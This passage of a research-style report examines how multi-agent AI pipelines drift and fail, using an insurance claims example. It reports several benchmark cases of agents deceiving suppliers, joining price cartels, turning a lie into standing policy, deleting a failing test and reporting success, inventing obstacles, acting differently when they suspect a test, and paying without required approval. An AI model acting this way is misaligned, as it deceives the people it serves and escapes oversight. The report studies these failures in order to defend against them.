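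Chen's fix, called constraint pinning, has the harness store the rules separately, put them back word for word after every compaction and check that they are still there. The pinned text took only about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of the 10,000 or more tokens at which production systems typically compact. With pinning, all seven models returned to zero violations. It did not make agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as purchases below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was simply present in the full context.

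By the rule of three, zero violations in 189 runs put an upper bound of about 1.6% on the violation rate, and the bound should be higher because the runs repeat only nine tasks. Pinning also requires a rule that someone can write down and quote, so an experienced claims handler's sense of when a file looks odd is harder to pin. For the payment limit, a hard check in the finance software is still safer.

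### Five ways for a constraint to lose its force

A rule can also stay in the context but stop controlling what the agents do. In the position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "constraint drift" to mean any loss of a rule's practical force as work passes through a group of agents. They consider a rule to have force if the agent has the rule when it acts, the rule stays attached to the permission the agent is using, something can check the action against the rule, and people can later reconstruct why the action went ahead. They distinguish five forms of drift, with examples from coding agents.

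| Form | Example from coding | Equivalent in the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | "Do not delete files outside this folder" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | "A person must approve payments above 5,000 dollars" becomes "take care with large payments" |
| Authority drift | Permission to read becomes permission to edit live settings | The fraud-check agent, which may read bank details, starts correcting them |
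| Information-flow drift | A secret key ends up in a message between agents | A claimant's medical history ends up in the shared notes file |
| Accountability drift | The log shows a deletion but no evidence that anyone authorised it | The log shows a payment but not who approved it |
| Utility-induced drift | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success | The intake agent invents missing dates so that more claims go through |

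The forms overlap, and Li and colleagues do not present the list as complete. The list is mainly useful for tracing a failure back to the point where the rule stopped working, which checking the final output can't do. In the claims pipeline, for example, every payment could be correct while medical details spread through the notes file.

Constraint drift includes some failures that don't develop over time. For example, an agent can put a secret key into its first message. Compaction, in which an agent's history is summarised to save space, is a clear case of memory drift. But permissions often widen and information often leaks when one agent hands work to another, and a short test of the agents working together could catch these failures.

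Li and colleagues propose keeping safety rules outside the conversation, as signed records with a version number and an expiry date. Software would check every critical action against the current records before allowing it. This goes further than pinning because enforcement no longer depends on the agent remembering or obeying the rule. But the software has to determine what each action will do, which is easy for a payment of 7,400 dollars but hard for a paragraph that might reveal a diagnosis.

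### Notes and skills that agents write for themselves

Compaction removes text that people supplied, while memory adds text that nobody in the company wrote or approved. An agent may store facts, rules of thumb or skills (saved procedures or small programs). When the harness puts a stored note back into the context, the note can work much like an instruction from the company.

The insurer's notes file contains the harmless entry "this garage tends to send its invoice twice". A few weeks later, an agent might shorten it to "ignore second invoices from this garage". If the same customer has a second accident, the pipeline would reject a valid invoice. Each edit looks reasonable, and the model has not changed since January.

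Something similar happened in a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model gets 500 dollars and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that hiding duplicate shipments was a policy, so dishonesty on one day became a standing rule for later days. A test of single decisions might catch the first lie, but it would not show the agent making it a routine.

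An agent's notes can also outlast the rules that should limit them. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates one agent running 20 vending machines for 180 days, and the agent's notebook survives every compaction. A harness with that design would keep the agent's own rule about the garage but could lose a company policy given in conversation.

An agent that stores its experience does not necessarily learn from it. On day 163 of one AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. The simulator rejected all four requests, and later that day the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and then the same correction. Shi and colleagues give this as an illustration and do not say how common such repeated errors are.

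### Replacing the model

Companies often replace models because new ones are better or cheaper, or because the vendor withdraws the old one. The replacement is usually deliberate, but it can also change an agent's behaviour in ways nobody chose, and those changes count as drift.

In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other agents. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. When run alone, Opus 5.5 earned an average of $9,235 over the simulated year, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. That difference is within the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Opus 5, but the change in collusion is hard to explain by chance. However, the two models faced different opponents, and an agent's opportunities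 to collude depend partly on its opponents.

OpenAI's models changed in the other direction. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Astra earned even more and never lied by that standard, so higher profit did not require lying.

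Newer model versions do not reliably behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was less deceptive than several of its predecessors, but that Claude Fable 5 was more deceptive than Opus 4.8. An insurer that tested its pipeline with one version would have little basis for assuming that the next would be at least as honest.

Replacing a model with a newer version can also change what the old tests measure. Fable 5.2 reacted far more strongly than Fable 5.1 when peralice announced a test. An insurer that reran its January tests after such an update might see an improvement that did not extend to real claims.

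Replacing only the model that writes the summaries can make an agent break more rules. Going by Chen's figures, if a company kept GLM-5.1 as its agent but switched to DeepSeek for the summaries, violations of soft rules would rise from 7% to 53%. An engineer might make that switch to save money, without thinking of it as a change to a safety control.

### Changes in data, tools and users

The software and people around the agent change too. If an update makes the finance software report amounts in cents, a payment agent that doesn't notice will read 60 dollars as 6,000 and send many small payments to a person for approval. That person may get used to approving them without looking, which weakens the approval limit even though the agent is still following its instructions. Once a few claimants discover that the fraud check passes claims with a police report number, more will supply one, real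 or invented.

An agent can also cause trouble by doing the same thing after its surroundings have changed. In one AutoVend run, Kimi K3 bought an identical bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of them did not sell at all in that period. It ordered 80 more units of one of these unsold products when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. A monitor that checked only for changes in the agent's behaviour would not have detected the problem.

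### Whether drift grows with time

All these channels could make a system slightly worse every week until it becomes unusable. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most specific figures for such a decline, but they come from simulations rather than working systems. Across 847 simulated workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, drift set in after a median of 73 interactions and cut the rate of successful tasks from 87.3% to 50.6%.

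The agents in Rath's model have "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long out of date. The first 20 interactions of each workflow are the baseline for everything afterwards. The model combines twelve measures, such as the similarity of answers, the choice of tools and agreement between agents, into a stability index between 0 and 1, using assumed weights. A quarter of the drift onsets come by interaction 52, which is about as early as the index can detect drift because it covers 50 interactions at a time.

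The paper never states the rule that makes the simulated agents change, so readers can't check its figure of 73 interactions before the onset of drift. That figure follows largely from how fast the index declines in the simulation. An index that starts at 0.94, as in Rath's control group, and loses 0.08 per 50 interactions will fall below 0.85 after about 56 interactions. The threshold also varies, from 0.85 for the onset of drift to 0.75 in the definition of the index and 0.70 in the comparison of success rates. A lower threshold would have given a later onset. The paper also refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months and to data from financial services, which makes the simulation sound like a study of real deployments. Its list of measures may be useful to someone designing a monitoring system, but its numbers are not evidence of how soon real agents drift.

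Simulated businesses run by actual language models are better evidence. Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced *Vending-Bench* and found that performance often deteriorated over long runs, even though each task was simple. Models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average of 15,515 dollars at the end of the simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout, with no sign of decline. This counts against the idea that long operation by itself makes agents worse. It is weaker evidence about their honesty, since an agent can lie to suppliers all year and still earn well.

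AutoVend reports less favourable results. Four of the five models earned less than a simple set of stock-control rules. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew less per day in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. Shi and colleagues warn that weather, holidays and the stock on hand also changed between the two periods, so the agents did not necessarily get worse at their job. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned more gross profit in the later period, but extra storage and delivery costs used up most of the gain. Its later results were worse partly because of commitments it had built up earlier, and a short test would not have shown those costs.

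In long simulations, as in short ones, a model can behave differently because it suspects a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. It recalled the benchmark's paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. In a real business, it might trade more boldly or be just as suspicious.

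Andon Labs also tests agents in live use with its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which they run real businesses with real money. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that three current models started five businesses each, with 1,000 dollars per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of 89 dollars, but made no sales. Three days is too short to reveal drift and rather short for judging a new business.

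The most direct argument that drift levels off comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?* They compared several small or medium-sized models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, at every turn of a conversation. Their measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

where $q_t(y)$ is the probability that the tested model gives to the next token $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. In one experiment the models rewrote a text under fixed rules while a user pressed them to break the rules. In another they played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. When the researchers repeated the original goal during the customer conversations, average divergence fell by 6%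 to 12%, and a language model acting as judge gave higher marks.

To show that something pulls the models back, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, high divergence tends to fall, and it settles at $-a/b$. But random noise would also produce a negative $b$. If $D_t$ is only noise around a fixed average $\mu$, the expected next value is always $\mu$, so the expected change is $\mu - D_t$, which gives $a = \mu$ and $b = -1$. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.95 and −1.25, about what pure noise would produce. Another, for the smallest model with reminders, is −2.44, which taken literally means swings that get larger every turn. For the 70-billion-parameter model, reminders raised the estimated level from 14.8 to 15.7.

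The experiments therefore give clearer evidence that drift did not grow than that a restoring force exists. They lasted only eight to ten turns, with no compaction, no stored notes and no change of model, so they cover only the first of the ways an agent in a company can drift. Since the reference model read the same conversation, the measure would also miss any drift that the two models shared. Behaviour can also be stable but poor. Without reminders, the simulated customers averaged less than 3 out of 5 for sticking to their goals.

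Together with the steady year-long runs on Vending-Bench 2, this makes a slow, inevitable decline look unlikely for the best current models. The clearest changes in the experiments came suddenly, when a summary dropped a rule or a new model took over. So for the insurer, a calm first month would be weak evidence of how the agent will behave the day after an update. It would be better to repeat the tests after each such event rather than only at fixed dates, and to include a test with a context full enough to trigger compaction.

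## Interaction: why safe agents can make an unsafe system

Even if the insurer retests all four agents after every update and finds no drift, the pipeline can still fail in ways those tests didn't show. Each test runs one agent on inputs that a tester chose, but in service most of an agent's inputs come from other agents.

### The argument from composition

The argument has four steps:

1. Each agent behaves acceptably on the inputs in its test.
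2. The tester fixed those inputs in advance, so nothing that other agents did could change them.
3. In service, other agents produce many of the inputs, and some of these differ from anything in the test.
4. An agent may behave differently on such inputs, so its test results need not carry over to the assembled system.

A small share of unfamiliar inputs can greatly increase an agent's failure rate. Suppose the assessment agent mishandles 0.1% of test claims, and 2% of the records it receives from the intake agent are unlike anything in the test. The test doesn't measure how the agent handles that 2%, so its failure rate in service could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.1%. Over six months, it could mishandle between about 90 and 1,900 of the 90,000 claims.

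A multi-agent system can also fail when every agent does its own job correctly. If the intake agent records repair costs with tax included and the assessment agent is instructed to add tax, the insurer overpays on every repair even though both agents follow their instructions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the system. Pricing algorithms, for example, can push one another's prices up while each follows its own rule.

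If the insurer specifies the handoffs tightly, step 3 fails. The intake agent could fill in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software could reject any form with a missing date or an unknown policy number. The assessment agent would then receive only the kind of form it was tested on. Software has to check the forms because, as *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out, a model follows a rule in its prompt only with some probability. But a form can pass every check and still be false, for example if the intake agent reads 2,400 dollars on an invoice as 4,200. Tight specification therefore protects against malformed handoffs much better than against false ones.

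The argument shows only that test results for single agents might not hold for the group. A group could also be safer than its members if agents catch one another's mistakes, so the size of the problem has to be measured.

### How many failures come from coordination

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (ordered records of what agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure and used a language model to label the traces. Miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information that another agent needed, made up 32.3% of the failures. Faults in the system's design made up 44.2%, and poor checking of the result made up 23.5%.

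So most failures were not miscoordination in the narrow sense. But testing each agent alone would probably also miss a vague division of roles or a missing final check. Many of the failures were fixable, and two of the fixes the researchers tried raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 points. The models in the study are now old, and the percentages for types of failure are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often a system fails.

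*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same categories to small open models. It reports coordination failures in 67.8% of conversations, and in 62.0% after training meant to improve collaboration. These figures can't be compared directly with the 32.3%, because they are percentages of conversations and one conversation can contain several kinds of failure.

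*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests coordination more directly. It puts teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game and gives them 100 tasks that no single character has the skills to complete. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons from the bars. In each round, every agent takes one action, such as moving, crafting, handing over an item or sending a chat message. Agents can't see what the others see, so they have to coordinate by chat. A team has 25 to 55 rounds, and a program then checks the state of the game.

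The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52.0% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20.0%. All four are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

Variants of the game help show what went wrong. With chat switched off, Gemini's success rate was 22.9%. A human-written plan didn't help agents without chat (17.6%), probably because they couldn't revise it when a step failed. When one agent could see all the messages and coordinate the team, success rose to 60.0%. Most of these percentages look like fractions of a 35-task subset on which the ordinary team scored 54.3%. If so, the team completed about eleven more tasks with chat, and only two more again with the coordinator. Much of the remaining difficulty would then lie in planning and sharing out resources, as Shu and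 colleagues also conclude.

Of 61 faulty chat messages in AgentWorld, the largest group (38%) were out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff that needed them. AgentWorld measures competence rather than safety, because failing at a game task harms nobody. But in a company, an agent with outdated information about what its colleagues have done could pay a claim twice.

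### An error that the next agents accept

Suppose the intake agent does misread the invoice and records 4,200 dollars instead of 2,400. The assessment agent finds that the policy covers the repair and proposes paying 4,200. The fraud-check agent compares the claim with earlier ones and finds nothing unusual. The sum is below the payment agent's 5,000-dollar limit, so it pays. The last three agents handle the record correctly, but none looks at the invoice.

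Agents often fail to check what they pass on. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) categorized the failures of agents solving puzzles together. These included 109 cases in which agents moved without confirming the layout and 64 in which they stated wrong counts without confirming them.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how errors pass from one agent to the next. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak ran eight arrangements of three models on 673 questions and concluded that the vast majority of unrecovered failures started with the planner. However, Barrak attributed a failure to the planner whenever it and the executor both ended up wrong, so a question too hard for all three agents counts as a planner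 error.

Barrak's other figures show that later agents repaired many of the planner's errors. On a set of exam questions, GPT-4o as planner gave a wrong first answer about 40% of the time. The final answer was wrong 23% of the time when two more copies of GPT-4o followed, and 9% of the time when a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed. But Gemini working alone got just under 8% wrong, so the mixed chain did no better than its best member.

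In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) also found that agents can correct one another. Over chains of three agents writing factual answers, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. But accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have dropped some correct material along with the false. The score depends partly on how closely a claim's wording matches a list of reference facts, so part of the improvement may come from changes in wording.

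In both experiments, every agent could see the original question. The insurer's later agents see only the intake agent's record, so they are much less likely to notice a misread invoice. Passing the invoice along with the record would let them catch it, but they would have more text to process.

Barrak also compared loose handoffs with structured ones, in which each agent passes on its answer in a checked, consistent format. The largest gain in accuracy was 36 points, from 61% to 98%, for three copies of Claude on programming questions, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 2 points. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model. The structured handoff can't explain most of the largest gain, because Claude as planner in the structured chains was right on 96% of the programming questions before handing anything over, while the same model working alone was right on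 only 54%. Clearer instructions or a stricter answer format probably account for much of that difference.

### False consensus from shared blind spots

The insurer could guard against misread invoices by adding a second assessment agent that works from the original documents. It would then pay a claim without human review only when both agents proposed the same sum.

Suppose each agent gets the sum wrong on 4% of claims, or 3,600 in six months. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 144 claims. If they propose the same wrong sum in 60% of those cases, about 86 bad payments get through. But suppose both agents struggle with the same blurred invoices, so that when one is wrong, the other has a 50% chance of being wrong too. Both will then be wrong on 1,800 claims, and at the same 60% rate, 1,080 bad payments get through. The second agent still catches most of the errors,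 but far fewer than the insurer would expect from independent checks.

The 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% at random. These rates apply only when both models are wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. Two agents also have more ways to differ when they propose a sum than when they choose among four options.

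Buying the second agent from another company would help only a little. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors in the four-option data only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. An insurer that chooses the two best models may therefore get two that make the same mistakes on the same claims.

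A larger panel has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. When its agents disagree, the insurer may do better to bring in a person than to take a vote.

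Shared errors also affect the tests. Kim and colleagues found that models overrate weaker models when grading them, because they mark an error as correct if they would have made the same one. An LLM judge used to test the pipeline could therefore miss the same bad payments as the second assessment agent.

### False consensus from conformity

Agents that start with different views can also talk one another out of them. Suppose the fraud-check agent marks a claim as suspicious because the damage doesn't match the described accident. The assessment agent replies that the garage is reliable, and the intake agent adds that the paperwork is complete. Neither reply addresses the damage, but the fraud-check agent withdraws its warning. The record shows three agents in agreement, which looks like stronger evidence than one agent's opinion but is weaker evidence than the original warning.

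*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which criticism from other agents led the minority to abandon a correct view. On another question, a chain of agents reached a confident forecast because the later ones did not check whether the earlier ones had any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how often conformity causes failures. Counting such failures would also be difficult because one failure can have several interacting causes, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out.

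The insurer can easily reduce conformity by making each agent record its view before it sees the others'. This doesn't help with shared blind spots, because agents with the same blind spot make the same mistake independently.

### A made-up file that becomes accepted fact

The assessment agent has to determine whether a garage needs to send photographs. It can't find a rule and writes in the shared notes, "According to the approved garage list, Northside Motors is exempt from photographs," although no such list exists. The next day the intake agent reads the note and stops asking Northside for photographs. The fraud-check agent sees claims without photographs, finds the note and marks the claims clear, citing the list. After two months, 150 claim records mention the list, so an agent that checks whether it is genuine will find 150 apparent confirmations. Agents in the AI Village, a long-running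 public experiment, similarly relied on a contact list that did not exist.

An agent can invent a claim in one step, but it takes many steps for a group of agents to accept it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents turn unverified claims into shared beliefs by storing and reusing them. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adds that each further endorsement makes a false claim look better supported.

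Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, give a condition for when such a claim spreads. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round from another agent whose output it reads, and $\delta$ the chance that an agent drops it again. While few agents hold the claim, it grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $A$ is a table of which agent reads which, and $\rho(A)$ is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. In a pure chain, no work returns to an earlier agent and $\rho(A) = 0$. A false claim can still travel to the end of the chain, but it can't grow by going round. If the insurer's four agents all read one another's notes, $\rho(A) = 3$. Even if each agent drops the claim in 10% of rounds, it will then spread as long as the chance of adopting it from any one colleague is above 3.3%. The notes file therefore turns a pipeline in which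 errors pass through once into one in which they can build up.

Xie et al. planted a single false claim in groups of agents with four different layouts, and 82% to 100% of the agents ended up adopting it. In the decentralised layout, the fitted chance of adopting the claim was 37% per round for each colleague, and the chance of dropping it was only 2.5%. The experiment measures how far a planted claim spreads, not how often agents invent one.

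False claims seem easier to correct early. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes single agents given rules they couldn't all satisfy at once. The agents invented obstacles, such as a service that had timed out, and stated them as fact. They stopped when given the correct data, but only if it came before the invention had become established. After several turns, they ignored it. If groups behave similarly, the insurer would do better to delete the note about Northside and everything based on it than to add a correction underneath.

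To do that, the insurer has to know where each note came from. The notes software could reject any note without a working link to a source document, which would have stopped the invented list on the first day. Xie and colleagues built a more general version that traces claims back through the messages and intervenes when an unsupported one starts to spread. It kept the planted error from taking over in at least 89% of runs.

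### Authority that grows through delegation

Similarly, a rule can weaken as it passes from agent to agent. On a claim for 7,400 dollars, the assessment agent writes, "Do not pay until the claims manager approves." The fraud-check agent adds its result and shortens this to "manager approval outstanding, to be confirmed at payment". The payment agent takes that as a formality and pays. No one authorized it to pay without approval, but the change of wording had that effect, even though the record still mentions the missing approval.

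Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* with simulated company tasks, such as sending out a document that still needs a security review. A reviewer had the full file, another step wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the full policy. The reviewer identified the missing approval in every case, so any later failure came from the handoff or from how the executor used it.

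| What the handoff did | Share of runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Stated the block directly | 0% |
| Left the approval for someone later to sort out | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 33.3% |
| Summarised the block over several stages | 31.9% |
| Fitted the block into an existing plan | 29.2% |
| Cited an earlier case or exception | 24.2% |

The experimenters designed most of these handoffs to weaken the rule, so the rates don't show how often handoffs weaken it by accident. But in a separate comparison, a handoff they describe as normal led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of 48 runs. Under the executor's instructions, a caveat alone is no reason not to act, which also inflates the rates. A more cautious agent would presumably stop more often.

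The best repair was a short structured record stating that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Adding all four fields to damaged handoffs cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. With every field except the stop label, the rate was 7.0%. This is better evidence for structured handoffs than Barrak's, because Sun and colleagues reused the same damaged handoffs and changed only the added fields. But agents still often fail to combine what each of them knows, even with role descriptions and standard procedures, which reduce design failures (*ToMAS*, 2026).

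Telling the executor to check for authorisation worked almost as well, with 1.6% forbidden actions, but the handoff record remained faulty. An insurer that looked only at final payments would count such a run as a success. The faulty record could still mislead the next agent without that instruction, so a test of the pipeline should cover the handoffs as well as the payments.

### Which failures need a long test

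Most of these failures can appear the first time the agents work together. Others grow only as the agents reuse what they have written.

| Mechanism | What one pass through the pipeline can show | What needs many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted error | A misread invoice leads to a wrong payment | The wrong sum enters the notes and affects later claims |
| Shared blind spots | Two agents propose the same wrong sum | Nothing further, unless the notes store it |
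| Conformity | An agent drops a correct warning | Past agreement discourages later warnings |
| Made-up file | An agent cites a list that doesn't exist | Other agents rely on the list and cite one another |
| Growing authority | A required approval becomes a formality | One exception becomes a precedent for others |

A short test of the assembled pipeline can find everything in the middle column if it includes enough suitable claims. The insurer would run 1,000 sample claims from photograph to payment. Each agent would work on what the others really produce, which answers the argument from composition because the tester no longer has to guess those inputs. The insurer can also plant errors on purpose, since it might have to wait a long time for enough natural ones. If it changes the sum in 100 intake records and the later agents catch every change, the rule of three puts the rate at which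 they miss such errors below about 3%.

But such a test uses the notes file as it is that day. By June the file will hold thousands of new entries, and the agents will again be working from inputs that nobody tested. This is the same problem of composition, except that the untested inputs now come from the pipeline's own earlier work.

Existing benchmarks cover little of this. AgentWorld runs for at most 55 rounds, and Vending-Bench follows one agent through a simulated year. *The Agent Board* (2026) proposes WaitBench, a test of coordination over long periods, but reports pilots of only three of the test's scenario families. Until such a test exists, the insurer can copy the live notes file every month and run the same sample claims with the copy. If the pipeline handled a claim from Northside Motors correctly in January but lets it through without photographs in March, the notes are the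 first place to look for the cause.

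## Predictability: whether the outcome of a long run can be foreseen

The insurer can replay sample claims with each month's notes file to see how its pipeline has changed. But in January, it would rather know how the pipeline will behave in June. According to the fourth premise, even watching the whole group closely in its first days isn't enough to predict this. Whether the premise holds depends on what the insurer wants to forecast and on why identical systems turn out differently.

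### One run and the spread of runs

Suppose the insurer could start 100 copies of the pipeline in January, with the same agents, notes and claims. By June, 80 copies might still work well, 15 might have stopped asking for photographs, and 5 might be rejecting most valid claims. If the insurer knew these proportions in advance, it could set aside money for the bad outcomes, but it still couldn't tell which outcome its one real pipeline would have.

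Copies differ partly because of random sampling, which also makes identical short tests give different scores. If nothing carries over from one claim to the next, these differences largely average out. With a failure rate of 0.1%, about 95 copies in 100 would each mishandle between 71 and 109 of their 90,000 claims.

Copies can also differ through amplification, in which an early accident changes what happens later. Suppose the assessment agent isn't sure whether to ask a certain type of garage for photographs, so it picks one of its earlier notes on the question at random and repeats the choice recorded there. The file starts with one note for each choice, and every claim adds a note of the choice made. This process is a Pólya urn. In each copy, the share of claims with photographs settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the agent tossed a fair coin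 for each claim instead, nearly every copy would be within a percentage point of 50% after 10,000 claims.

The long-run share for a single urn can't be forecast in January, but it becomes easier to forecast after watching the urn for a while. If the agent asks for photographs in 20 of the first 30 claims, the long-run share has a 95% chance of falling between about 49% and 81%. After 200 of the first 300, the range narrows to about 61% to 72%. Amplification therefore makes a run hard to forecast before it starts, but it can make early observation more informative, because early choices largely determine later ones. Real agents don't copy their notes at random, so experiments are needed to measure how strongly small differences grow.

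### Small differences in a supply chain

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) measures this growth in a simulated supply chain. Four agents each run one company: a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers buy about 12 units per period from the retailer, and each company orders from the next one up the chain. An order normally takes three periods to arrive. The main measure is the bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A ratio above 1 means that the company's orders vary more than customer demand does.

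In some games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three of the twelve periods. Amar played these games with OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna and then repeated them with the same prompts, settings and customer demand. No call to the model failed in either round, so only the randomness in the model's output could make the results differ. For one of the three demand sequences, the ratios were:

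| Company | First run | Identical rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Distributor | 5.9 | 36.6 |
| Factory | 6.9 | 113.4 |
| Supplier | 6.6 | 94.2 |

The retailer behaved much the same in both runs, but the difference was far larger further up the chain. The agents tended to order nothing for a while and then a large batch. If the retailer places its batch one period later, the distributor may see a lull followed by a rush, and its own orders to the factory may swing even more. Orders could also swing less in a rerun. For another demand sequence, the supplier's ratio fell from 94.2 to 28.0.

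The fire's apparent effect changed between rounds. In the first, it made hardly any difference to the factory's average ratio, although some calls had failed in that round's games without a fire. In the second, it seemed to multiply the ratio by about six. But in both rounds, the two models that Amar reran produced larger swings than a simple rule of passing every order on unchanged. The share of customers' orders filled was easier to predict than the factory's ratio. Every model filled at least 94% of orders in every game, while a forecast of the factory's ratio based on one run could have been wrong by a factor of 16.

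The factor of 16 may be unusually large, because these were short games with small models that kept no memory of their own reasoning, and a variance calculated from twelve periods is noisy. Still, the insurer could expect something similar if its intake agent passed on claims in bursts. The number of claims paid per month might be steady while the workload of the people who approve large payments varied greatly from one run to another.

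### Agents that follow one another

In the supply chain, differences grow as they pass from one company to the next. They can also grow when agents see what earlier agents chose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which agents were asked to recommend songs that no model had seen before. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

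The researchers tested 13 models, each in 17 separate worlds. In one world, 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight worlds of 720 agents, the agents saw the counts next to titles in random order, and in another eight the most recommended songs also came first. The worlds of each kind started identically, so differences between them show how far chance can carry a group. The measure of unpredictability is

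$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\;\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|p_j(i)-p_k(i)\right|$$

where $p_j(i)$ is the share of world $j$'s recommendations that went to song $i$, and the inner sum runs over the 28 possible pairs of eight worlds. If a song gets 10% of the recommendations in one world and 2% in another, that pair contributes 8 percentage points to the song's average. If every world ends up with the same chart, $U$ is zero.

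When agents chose independently, $U$ was close to zero for every model, but it was much higher when they could see the counts. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes each agent somewhat less random, did not reduce $U$ overall among the models without a reasoning mode. Letting agents read twelve songs instead of four reduced $U$, but not enough to change the main pattern.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the models with people in the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which participants in parallel online markets could listen to and download unfamiliar songs. When the songs were in random order, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. When the most popular songs came first, the models without a reasoning mode were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. More capable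 models generally herded less, so the best models of late 2026 might do better still on this task.

People also corrected early mistakes more reliably. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity matched the independent ranking better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others. But the people listened to music while the agents only read lyrics, and the two groups had different songs and different ways of choosing, so the comparison can't show that the models themselves caused the difference.

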